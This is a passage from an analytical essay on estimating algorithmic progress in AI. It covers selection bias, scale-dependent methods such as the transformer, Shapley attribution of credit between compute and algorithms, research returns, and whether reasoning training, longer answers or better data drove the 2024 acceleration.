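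Pooling the estimates gives a narrower range but doesn't solve this problem. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) combined a result from inference prices with three from training and got 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli mainly wanted to estimate the efficiency of running models, so this range shouldn't replace the wider ones for training.

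### When developers choose their compute

The 2024 equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption can badly distort the result. Developers see how well their methods work in small experiments before they decide how large a model to train. If the quality of their methods is correlated with the size of the training run, the fit will attribute part of the effect of one to the other.

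Whitfill analyses a simple case in which only the amount of training data matters:

ln L = constant − β × (ln D + g × t + ε).

Here β is the effect of data, t is the date in years, and g is the true annual growth in the logarithm of efficiency. The last term, ε, is how much better or worse a developer's methods are than the average for that date. Nobody observes ε, so the analyst has to fit the equation without it. With enough models, Whitfill's result can be written as

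estimated g = (g × v − s × c)/(v + c),

where s is the annual growth of ln D, v is the variance of ln D around its trend, and c is the covariance between ln D and ε. If c is zero, the estimate is correct.

Suppose efficiency actually grows 3× a year, training sets grow 4× a year, and v is 1. If c is 0.3, developers with better methods use more data. The fit then attributes some of the methods' benefit to the data, and estimated progress falls to 1.7× a year. If c is −0.3, developers with better methods use less data. The fit then underestimates the effect of data and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time, so estimated progress rises to 8.7× a year.

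Either sign is plausible. A company with excellent engineers may have both the best methods and the largest training sets. But a company whose methods are far ahead can release the leading model without an especially large training run, while a rival needs a larger run to match it.

Whitfill simulated the bias using the actual dates and training-set sizes from the 2024 study. True progress in the simulation was 45% a year. The average estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on an assumption about how much developers differ, which nobody has measured well.

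Some evidence suggests that the bias could be larger still. Experiments that hold methods fixed give a β of around 0.37, but the 2024 fit gives only 0.04. As a first pass, Whitfill suggests that the growth rate may be overstated ninefold, which would reduce 3× a year to 1.13×. However, selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap. According to Whitfill's formula, selection strong enough to shrink β that much would also have inflated the effect of time. After correcting for both, progress would be positive only if training sets had grown by less than about 12% a year, and they almost certainly grew much faster. Ho and colleagues attribute the low β to the range of model sizes in their data.

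Randomly assigning compute or methods to training runs would remove the bias. Studying events that changed a developer's compute without affecting its methods, such as a late delivery of chips, would also remove it if enough were on record. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) partly corrects the bias by estimating a separate level of efficiency for each developer. This accounts for lasting differences between companies, but it doesn't help if a company trains a larger model whenever it finds a better method.

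Estimating k within model families avoids most of the problem, but Ho and colleagues' regression on compute and date does not. Its results imply a k of about 0.12, below the family average of 0.168. Negative selection would produce a gap in that direction, but so would random errors in the compute estimates. The gap could also arise if the LLaMA families are unrepresentative of other developers' models.

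### Whether these methods can detect a change in the rate

Explaining the acceleration of 2024 requires two rates of efficiency growth, one for before the change and one for after it. The 3× a year for 2012 to 2023 and Scher's 16× or 57× for 2023 to 2025 don't show that efficiency growth sped up, because the earlier figure measures text prediction after pre-training and the later ones measure how little compute developers needed to match existing benchmark scores. The rate could appear to rise between the two studies even if it had stayed the same. To show a change, an analyst has to apply the same method to both periods.

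In 2024, Ho and colleagues tested whether algorithmic progress had sped up by letting its rate differ before and after a cutoff year, which they varied from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but usually only slightly. The difference was pronounced only for 2017, the year the transformer appeared, and their data included few models from before then. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but that their test was too weak to rule out a smaller one. Their data also end before the 2024 acceleration.

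Scher's results allow a rough comparison closer to the right date. The median gain is 13× a year for the four capability levels whose lines start in March 2023, and 17× for the other eight, whose lines start in July 2024 or later. That difference means very little because individual levels range from 2× to 30,000×. The earlier lines also continue into 2024 or 2025, so the two groups overlap in time.

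To estimate the smallest change this method can detect, suppose an analyst has six evenly spaced models in each of two periods of T years, and a model's compute typically differs from the trend by a factor of m. The difference between the two rates is significant at the 95% level only if one annual gain is at least about m^(3.3/T) times the other.

| Typical deviation from the trend | One year each side | Two years each side | Three years each side |
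|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 3.8× | 2.0× | 1.6× |
| 2× | 10× | 3.2× | 2.2× |
| 3× | 38× | 6.2× | 3.4× |

In the earlier example, efficiency growth had to rise 12-fold, from 3× to 36× a year, to double the overall pace of progress. With one year of data before and after the change and deviations of 2×, even a change that large would be barely significant, and random error would hide it in more than a third of cases. With two years of data on each side, it would be easy to detect if the compute estimates were good enough. However, deviations of 3× are quite possible, since GPT-5 and Grok 4 differ fivefold, and few compute estimates exist for closed models released after early 2025.

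Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, divided thousands of open models into four periods ending in March 2025. For each period, they fitted a curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute, placed so that 98% of models fall below it. If methods improve, more than 2% of the next period's models should land above the old curve. On four of six benchmarks, the share above the curve stayed within two percentage points of 2%. On difficult mathematics problems, the curve moved clearly upwards, most between the first and second periods. That comparison covers the most time because the first period goes back to 2022, so the larger shift doesn't show that progress was faster. Using this many models reduces the noise, but many of them are fine-tuned versions of the same base models, so they provide little evidence about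 frontier training.

The 2025 equation gives separate rates for the frontier before and after the trend break that Ho and colleagues found in April 2024. If k was 0.168 and compute grew at the same rate throughout, efficiency growth rose from about 1.8× to 13× a year, or roughly sevenfold. With k between 0.12 and 0.20, the increase is between 5-fold and 17-fold. If compute growth for these models slowed at about the same time, the increase was larger.

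But this only restates the acceleration in different units, and a false break in the index would produce a false break in efficiency. The calculation also assumes that k stayed the same when developers began to train reasoning models. The regression on compute and date can also produce a false break if its selection bias changes. In the example above, efficiency grew 3× a year throughout, but the estimate would jump from 3× to 8.7× if developers with better methods began to choose smaller runs. OpenAI made such a choice when it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

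## Why compute and algorithms have no unique split

Better data would narrow estimates of algorithmic progress, but even perfect data would not always give one correct division of progress between compute and algorithms. Some methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so their contribution depends on how much compute the developer uses. Spending pays for both larger training runs and the research that finds better methods, so part of algorithmic progress is an effect of spending.

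### Methods that gain more at larger scale

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency improved 10× a year, its methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that this is implausible because the two designs are not that different.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a team based mainly at MIT looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for pre-training. In experiments called ablations, the team trained a small transformer with 3.6 million adjustable values, changed one component at a time back to its older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error. The gains were small. Moving the step that rescales signals inside the network cut the compute needed by a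 factor of 1.87, a newer optimiser (the rule for adjusting the network's values) by 1.67, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. Changing the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

The gains from separate improvements also don't multiply. The individual effects of four of the later improvements imply a combined 3.55-fold saving in compute, but a transformer without any of the four needed only 1.33 times as much. The team suggests that an old component does more harm in a modern network than it did among the parts it was designed for. Combining the results of separate ablations therefore overstates progress, even before considering the effect of compute.

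The innovations that the team could ablate accounted for a gain of less than tenfold at this scale, and estimates from other studies added less than another tenfold. To look for the rest of the 22,000-fold gain, the team trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes. The LSTM is an older network that processes text one word at a time. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 29 times at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

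The reason is that the transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. The team fitted each design with the equation

L − 1.9 = a × F^(−α),

where L is the prediction error, F is training compute, and 1.9 is the error that no model could remove. The exponent α came out at 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two errors equal gives the transformer's efficiency gain:

gain = constant × F^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = constant × F^0.39.

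Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 2.4. A method whose gain grows with training compute is called a scale-dependent innovation.

The team found one other, which is how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. By the MIT team's formula, switching to the DeepMind rule saves almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ and about 7 at 10²³.

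Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, all the innovations together account for a 3,360-fold gain. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction make up 88% of that gain on a log scale. The remaining factor of about 2.7 comes from the four later improvements and from mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word. The original estimate is 6.5 times larger than the 3,360-fold total. The difference may reflect better data, better ways of splitting text into units, or many small, unmeasured improvements.

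Epoch AI objects that the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions concern training runs about five orders of magnitude larger. The final set of experiments took only three days on eight chips of a type that Nvidia introduced in 2017. The team tested how much the extrapolation matters by changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while holding the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×, but the two scale-dependent innovations supplied most of it in each case.

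The existence of the effect is therefore much better established than its size. An earlier study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do, although comparisons of other designs have found little difference. The MIT team may have missed some scale dependence. It credited mixture of experts with a constant factor of 2, but *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites one estimate of 7× at 10²² FLOP and another of 20× at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both the gain grows with compute. Counting mixture of experts as scale-dependent, even at a factor of 2, would raise the scale-dependent share from 88% to about 96%. Forethought also cites evidence that filtering the training text helps small runs but harms sufficiently large ones, so some methods may have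 the opposite pattern.

A scale-dependent invention can also speed up progress for as long as compute keeps growing, whereas in the simple accounting model an invention produces one jump and the trend then continues at its old pace. Once developers had switched from LSTMs to transformers, growing compute 4× a year had the same effect as growing it almost 7× a year had before. If efficiency otherwise improved 3× a year, the switch would make overall progress 22% faster. To double the pace by itself, an invention would have to be much more scale-dependent than the transformer, because growing compute 4× a year would need to have the same effect as growing it 48× a year had before. There is no factual answer to whether the invention or the compute deserves credit for the faster pace, since neither would have produced it alone.

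### The same method counted in two orders

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers. Mixture of experts improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a developer adopts the method and also raises its training compute from 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The old method would have needed 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, so effective compute has risen 400,000-fold.

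The method's contribution is 1.1× if the analyst counts it first and attributes everything else to compute, but 4× if the analyst counts compute first.

| Order of counting | Credit to the method | Credit to compute | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method first | 1.1× | 364,000× | 400,000× |
| Compute first | 4× | 100,000× | 400,000× |
| Shapley average | 2.1× | 191,000× | 400,000× |

The Shapley figure for the method is the square root of 1.1 × 4, the geometric mean of the two gains, because the Shapley calculation averages their logarithms. When efficiency gains are the same at every scale, taking logarithms makes the order irrelevant. Here the order still matters, because the method and the extra compute together produce a factor of 4/1.1, or about 3.6, that neither produces alone. The Shapley average gives each of them half of that factor on the log scale. This is a reasonable way to share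 credit, but no experiment could show that an equal split is correct.

In this example, the method's share of total progress is small in any order, from 0.7% to 11% on the log scale, because compute grew so much. The order matters far more for judging how good the method is, since the method looks like a 10% improvement in one order and a fourfold improvement in another.

The rate of algorithmic progress has the same ambiguity. Suppose a developer trains transformers without changing their design and increases only the compute, by a factor of 4.2 a year. The efficiency of its methods grows by more than 60% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against other transformers of the same design. An analyst who chose an old enough baseline could therefore report years of rapid algorithmic progress even though the developer had discovered nothing.

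Forethought estimates how much of past progress depended on compute growth, using figures from the first version of the MIT paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the actual path of compute growth. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, about half as much on a log scale. Most of that 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, so progress at constant compute has been much slower since then. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* likewise estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer, contributed perhaps another 10×.

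### Measuring again at the current scale

Davidson asks whether AI systems could cause an explosive acceleration by improving their own algorithms while the supply of computing hardware stayed nearly constant. If past algorithms became efficient only because compute grew, the historical rate of progress overstates what such systems could achieve. Davidson accepts this but thinks the overstatement is small, because AI companies probably compare new methods with those from a few months or a year earlier, and compute grows only modestly in that time.

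Suppose a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It estimates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, and reports an efficiency gain of 3.3×. To remove the effect of compute growth, it would have to train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×. The company's usual calculation therefore overstates progress by a third. This error is far smaller than the error from comparing a method's gain across a thousandfold increase in compute.

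The size of the error depends on how fast a method's gain grows with scale and how long the company waits between measurements. The table shows the factor by which a measurement overstates the gain from a method introduced just after the previous measurement. These factors hold if compute grows 5× a year and the gain rises smoothly with compute, either at the rate in Davidson's example or at the rate the MIT team found for the transformer.

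| Time between measurements | Compute growth | Method in Davidson's example | Transformer against LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5× | 1.05× | 1.2× |
| 1 year | 5× | 1.2× | 1.9× |
| 4.3 years | 1,000× | 2.2× | 15× |

Measuring more often reduces the error, as Davidson expects, at least for a single method. Several new methods in one year would add to the error. If a method like Davidson's arrived every quarter, annual measurement would overstate the year's progress by a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.2 for quarterly measurement.

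However, Davidson is guessing how companies make these calculations. No company has published them, and Davidson urges companies to release the results of training new methods at the previous year's scale. The argument also does little to defend the public estimates, which compare models many years apart.

The NanoGPT speedrun is the best public record of repeated measurement at a fixed scale. Competitors train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach combined the speedrun's records with earlier data on GPT-2 and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year from 2019 to 2026. Adding a rough allowance for better data raises this to about 2.2. Both figures are below the nearly 3× a year that Ho and colleagues found for pre-training, as one would expect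 if growing compute had inflated that estimate.

But the speedrun can't show whether Davidson is right about frontier companies. It fixes compute at a level where scale-dependent methods save little, whereas Davidson's proposed correction would fix it at the level of last year's best model. Contestants have also tuned their methods to this one task, and the competition's founder says some tricks probably won't work in larger models. The speedrun data imply a total gain of 6.8× from 2019 to 2023, while the MIT team's experiments account for only 2.9×. Gundlach suspects that the difference comes partly from over-tuning and partly from innovations the experiments missed.

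Frequent measurement also does not remove the choice between orders. It credits each method with the saving it produced at the scale where it first appeared, and credits compute with any later increase in that saving. The credit for Davidson's method would be 1.1× if researchers had found it when training runs used 10²⁰ FLOP, and about 1.8× if they had found it at 10²² FLOP, even though the method and the final model would be the same. This rule suits a forecast of progress at constant compute, but it would be misleading as a measure of how much the method contributes to today's models.

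### Money also buys algorithms

The direct effect of spending on training is the gain it would bring if algorithms stayed the same. The total effect also includes the gain from improvements in algorithms that the money paid for.

Algorithmic efficiency is partly a consequence of spending, so an analyst who compares models of equal efficiency measures only the direct effect of spending. That is a mistake if the question is the total effect, because it treats efficiency as a confounder. The disagreement over AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration depends on a similar choice.

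Economists describe how research leads to better methods with an idea production function. A common version is

g = θ × R^λ × A^(−β),

where A is algorithmic efficiency, g is the growth of its logarithm in a year, and R is research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, and β is above 0 if ideas become harder to find as methods improve. The constant θ sets the overall pace. If g has been steady for some years, the growth of R must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which means that

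g = (λ/β) × growth of ln R.

The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research. According to Davidson, the usual way to estimate it is to divide the growth of efficiency by the growth of research inputs.

Research effort itself depends on labour L and research compute K. The simplest assumption is

ln R = 0.67 × ln K + 0.33 × ln L,

where the weights roughly match the shares of compute and staff in research costs. Between late 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7× a year and its staff about 2.3×. Research effort then grew about 3.2× a year, and compute supplied three quarters of that growth on a log scale. If efficiency improved 3× a year, the returns to research were 0.96.

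We can use these figures to estimate what would happen if a developer froze its whole budget for a year. Suppose that λ is 1 and that, with a growing budget, training compute would have risen 4× and efficiency 3×. Under the freeze, training compute stays constant. Researchers keep finding better methods, but efficiency rises only 2.1× because research effort no longer grows while ideas get harder to find.

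| | Budget grows | Budget frozen | Effect of a year's budget growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4× | 1× | 4× (direct) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 2.1× | 1.4× (through research) |
| Effective compute | 12× | 2.1× | 5.8× (total) |

On a log scale, the direct effect of budget growth is 56% of the year's progress and the total effect is 71%. If the freeze lasted a second year, efficiency would rise only about 1.5× in that year, and the total effect over both years would reach 77%. Spending's share therefore depends on how much time the analyst allows for the freeze to affect algorithms. Crediting all efficiency gains to "algorithms" would instead give spending a 56% share in every year.

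The calculation depends on the efficiency estimate. If efficiency improved 10× a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the returns to research would be about 2, and a freeze would have a different effect. Accounting for scale-dependent innovations lowers the estimated returns. If half of the 3× yearly improvement, measured on a log scale, came from methods that gained value as training runs grew, only the other half could be attributed to research, and its returns would fall to about 0.5. According to Epoch AI, existing models of research returns omit this correction. In Tadepalli's simulations, the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI research could accelerate itself with compute and human labour fixed, more than all the other inputs combined.

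Larger training runs can also make it easier for researchers to find new methods. Forethought points out that when a method's advantage grows with scale, a larger experiment makes it easier to distinguish that advantage from the effects of careful tuning. Even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale, but it might have looked no better in a small experiment. If so, larger training runs would have led to better algorithms even with the same staff and number of experiments.

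### Whether researchers can replace compute

The weights of 0.67 and 0.33 rest on the assumption that labour can partly make up for a shortage of research compute. Researchers might do so by choosing experiments more carefully or by learning to predict the results of large runs from small ones. But they may still need large experiments to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large.

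The standard measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which companies raise their use of compute relative to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. At σ = 0, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. At σ = 1, the weighted formula above applies. At higher values, either input can easily replace the other.

A regression using data from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024 estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.68 once uncertainty in the data is included. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the companies shifted heavily towards it, as would be expected if compute could replace labour.

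The same analysts then measured research compute by the number of frontier-sized experiments it could run, and estimated σ at −0.10 (standard error 0.30). The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is close enough to zero to suggest that researchers and large experiments cannot replace each other at all. Frontier-sized experiments became more expensive as models grew, yet the companies did not use many more researchers for each experiment.

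| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort after a tenfold increase in researchers, with compute fixed |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× |
| 1 | 3.2× |
| 0 | no change |

(The table gives the two inputs equal weight at the start.)

Neither estimate is much evidence about σ. The analysts prefer the second, but it rests on a weak assumption. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they multiplied each company's training compute by a single ratio that the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Dividing the result by training compute gives the same number of frontier-sized experiments every year, so that number will appear not to respond to prices. The first estimate uses the same invented figures for research compute. It is also weakened by the possibility that companies bought more compute because larger models required it, not because compute could do the work of researchers.

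A low σ would also mean that credit for better algorithms can't be divided uniquely between researchers and their compute. If neither can produce more without the other, removing either one removes all the growth, so one could attribute all of it to either.

### Experiments that could settle part of the dispute

Epoch AI suggests repeating the ablations at larger scale and observing what happens to progress when researchers run short of compute. The most direct way to do the second would be to assign compute budgets at random to similar research teams for a fixed period, then test their methods at the same scale. If teams with a tenth of the compute did nearly as well, labour could replace compute, and cuts to research compute would do little to slow algorithmic progress. If they did much worse, most of the effect of research spending would come from the compute. Teams could not share results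 during the trial, because shared ideas would make the budgets seem less important than they were.

Training old and new methods at a series of scales would show whether the efficiency gain stays constant as scale increases. If it did, compute and algorithms would make separate contributions on a log scale, and the order in which they were counted would not matter. If the gain grew, the runs would measure the joint contribution but could not show how to divide it between the two. The same runs would also show how well small experiments predict large ones, which affects how much research compute a developer needs.

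A third kind of experiment would vary the training data while keeping the algorithm fixed, and then do the reverse. The MIT team did no experiments with data, and the speedrun holds data constant. If most of the efficiency gain came from data, much of what analysts call algorithmic progress would result from spending on data, and less of it from research labour.

These experiments need not be as large as frontier training runs. Experiments of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP would be far cheaper and still shorten the MIT team's extrapolation by several orders of magnitude.

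### Which question each share answers

The right share depends on what the analyst wants to imagine changing.

| Question | Share to use |
|---|---|
| How much would a method have helped if training runs had not grown? | Its gain at the old scale (1.1× in Davidson's example) |
| How much more compute would today's model have needed without it? | Its gain at today's scale (4×) |
| How should one divide credit when neither cause comes first? | The Shapley average (2.1×) |
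| How fast would algorithms improve if training runs stopped growing now? | Repeated measurements at a fixed scale close to today's |
| What did larger training runs do, apart from any research? | The direct effect of spending on training |
| What would happen if a developer cut its whole budget? | The total effect of spending |

The choice of split can matter a great deal for policy. Forethought discusses a proposed treaty that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. Its drafters worry that better algorithms would undermine the cap, because the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, effective compute under the cap would rise tenfold in 2.1 years. If half of that fall, measured on a log scale, happens only because training runs keep growing, effective compute under the cap would grow 1.7× a year, and the tenfold rise would take 4.2 years. It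 could take even longer, because much of the historical progress at constant compute came from the transformer, and researchers under the cap might not find another method as good.

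## Testing new training methods, data and inference compute as causes of the 2024 acceleration

Growth in training compute can explain at most about half of the faster progress that followed September 2024. The other candidates are a new training method, longer answers and better data. Developers adopted all of these within about a year, so the timing of the acceleration is weak evidence of which one was responsible. An analyst needs observations that would differ depending on the cause.

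### What changed

In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, a model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to reason in the ways that led to correct ones. Models trained this way learn to write long chains of reasoning, in which they try several approaches and correct their own mistakes. The new method therefore also increased the compute used for inference.

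Developers were also buying new kinds of data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge describes companies paying doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions with worked answers. They also paid for training environments, such as close copies of the Amazon and Airbnb websites, where a model can practise tasks and get a grade. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion by 2025.

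| Cause | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | Faster gains in mathematics and programming, starting with the first reasoning models | The subjects fit, but other models had probably begun to improve faster already |
| Inference compute | Most of the gain disappears when answers are equally long | True of an early reasoning model, less so of later ones |
| Better data | Models without reasoning training also improve faster | They gained 11 ECI points in a year, after almost none the year before |

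Looking at which subjects improved is the weakest of these tests. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, compared reasoning models with similar models that lacked reasoning training. Scores essentially did not improve on about 10% of benchmarks, but rose by more than five percentage points on most of the others. The gains were large in mathematics and very small in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing and editing.

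This pattern counts against pre-training compute as the main cause, since larger pre-training runs tend to improve most subjects together. But it doesn't distinguish between the three causes in the table. A long chain of reasoning helps more with a mathematics problem than with recognising a street, and mathematics and programming were also among the subjects for which developers bought and generated the most data. One exception to the pattern is AidanBench, a test of open-ended answers that no program can simply mark right or wrong, on which several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 even though it probably had more training compute.

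### Progress before the first reasoning model

The single-bend fit puts the acceleration in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. This is only weak evidence against reasoning models as the cause, because a fit that allows no jump has to bend early to approximate one. Another objection is that three of the eleven record-setting models after that date (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) had no reasoning training, though one of them may be misdated.

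A better objection, which needs no break date, is that models without reasoning training also sped up. In the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026, the best such model rose from 126.2 in March 2023 to 126.5 in February 2024, and then to 137.6 in February 2025. The average of 6 points a year for these models combines a year of almost no improvement with a year of 11 points. A straight line through the nine records from the second year also rises 11 points a year, not far below the 14 for reasoning models.

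Part of the faster progress that year has other possible explanations. Some of it may be a recovery from the lull after GPT-4. GPT-4.5, the last of the nine models, used roughly ten times GPT-4's training compute, though leaving it out barely changes the slope. Five of the nine came out after o1-preview, and their developers may have trained them on the outputs of reasoning models or with reinforcement learning that didn't encourage long answers.

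The evidence from before September 2024 is limited. Between Claude 3 Opus in February and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, the record rose 3.5 points, a pace of 11 a year. But Opus's 90% interval runs from 122 to 129, so the true rise could be anywhere from 1 to 8 points. Uncertainty about the break date could explain the five-month gap, but not why models without reasoning training improved so much over the whole year. Something else probably helped them, and better data is the most obvious candidate.

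### One model with and without reasoning training

The cleanest way to measure the effect of reasoning training is to apply it to a copy of a base model and test both versions. If both write answers of the same length, the difference in their scores is the effect of the training. Any further change in score when the trained version writes longer answers is the effect of the extra inference compute.

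Developers could run this experiment easily, but outsiders have to guess which released models share a base. The table compares four pairs that probably do, using Epoch AI's scores with each model answering at its usual length. The last column uses the k from the LLaMA families, which implies that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 9 ECI points.

| Without reasoning training | With reasoning training | Gain in ECI points | Equivalent increase in training compute |
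|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | o1-preview | 6.7 | 6× |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | o1 | 13.3 | 30× |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.6 | 6× |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.5 | 7× |

Ho and Berg got a similar answer from individual benchmarks. They fitted an S-curve of score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models, and used it to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would have needed to match the reasoning model. The compute-equivalent gain is that amount divided by the base model's actual compute. The gain for o1 over GPT-4o was about 9× on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Across benchmarks and pairs of models, the gains ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of around 10×.

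The actual increase in training compute was probably below 20%, so this was a very large gain in efficiency. The estimate is uncertain because the S-curve does not account for other improvements in pre-training, which could make the estimate too low, and because some of the test questions may have been in the training data.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, a long period of reasoning, so Ho and Berg could also estimate how much of the gain came from training. About half of the gain, on a log scale, remained when extended thinking was off. If the total gain was tenfold, training and extended thinking each contributed a factor of about 3.2.

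But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The philosopher Toby Ord corrected for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He plotted the newer model's scores against the logarithm of answer length, drew a line through them, and measured how far the older model's score fell below that line at its own answer length. That distance is the gain from training with answer length held fixed.

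| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

(The gains are in percentage points.)

The answers became up to 30 times as long. In a later essay, Ord cites two estimates that running a model with 1,000 times more compute helps about as much as training it with 100 times more. By that rule, 30 times more inference compute is equivalent to about 10 times more training compute, enough to account for all of Ho and Berg's central estimate. The match is partly luck, but it makes the large share Ord attributes to longer answers more believable.

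Ord counts the gain from training first and the gain from longer answers second. As with scale-dependent methods, the order matters, because reasoning training taught the model to make good use of a long answer. If the untrained model would have gained nothing by writing more, counting longer answers first would credit training with all 34 points gained on MATH Level 5, instead of 6. The Shapley value, which averages the two orders, would credit training with 20 points, or 59%.

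An untrained model can make some use of extra computing, for example by answering a question many times and choosing the most common answer. The correct Shapley share for training is therefore lower than 59%, but nobody has published the measurement needed to calculate it for this pair. Ord's results do show that most of the early gain was available only to people who paid for longer answers.

### Whether better data explains the change

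Millidge argues that most of what analysts call algorithmic progress is progress in data. The main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has a design very similar to Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from huge amounts of artificial text about mathematics, code and factual questions. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have spent years preparing them for one exam. That child will beat an equally able one who has never seen that kind of question, but may know less about everything else.

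The comparison isn't as clean as Millidge suggests, because the Qwen3 models also had reasoning training, and the largest ones use mixture of experts. Millidge admits that the argument rests on experience rather than detailed evidence, and proposes testing it by training models with the methods of 2022 and of 2025, each on data from both years, using the same compute.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a small-scale experiment of this kind. The researchers chose one public training method and one public text dataset to represent each stage of progress from 2019 to 2025. They trained models using combinations of these with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The researchers report that better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better methods by a factor of 3.7.

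The researchers measured a joint gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, which is less than the 44× that multiplying the two separate gains would give. If both separate gains start from the 2019 baseline, data accounts for 92% of the joint gain on a log scale if counted first and 52% if counted second. The average of the two, known as the Shapley value, is 72%. Data therefore contributes more in either order, but the margin is much less certain than the two original figures suggest.

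Frontier models may differ, since filtering the text helps small training runs more than large ones. The researchers also think the main benefit of better methods was to make very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models can't measure. The collections of text were mostly filtered versions of the same web pages, so the experiment didn't test the effect of the expert answers and training environments that developers bought in 2024.

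Even if data supplied most of the progress over these six years, it would explain the acceleration only if it began to improve faster. Nobody has published a time series that shows this, and Millidge only guesses that spending on data labelling grows three- to fourfold a year. Millidge thinks that progress from 2022 to 2024 came mostly from larger models and more and better data, and that real algorithmic advances, including reinforcement learning, have contributed more since then.

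Better data may still have made the new method possible, because a model learns from trial and error only if some of its attempts succeed. Millidge suggests that reinforcement learning began to work because better training data had made base models good enough to solve some of the problems unaided. If so, neither the data nor the method would have produced the acceleration alone.

### When a larger model does part of the work

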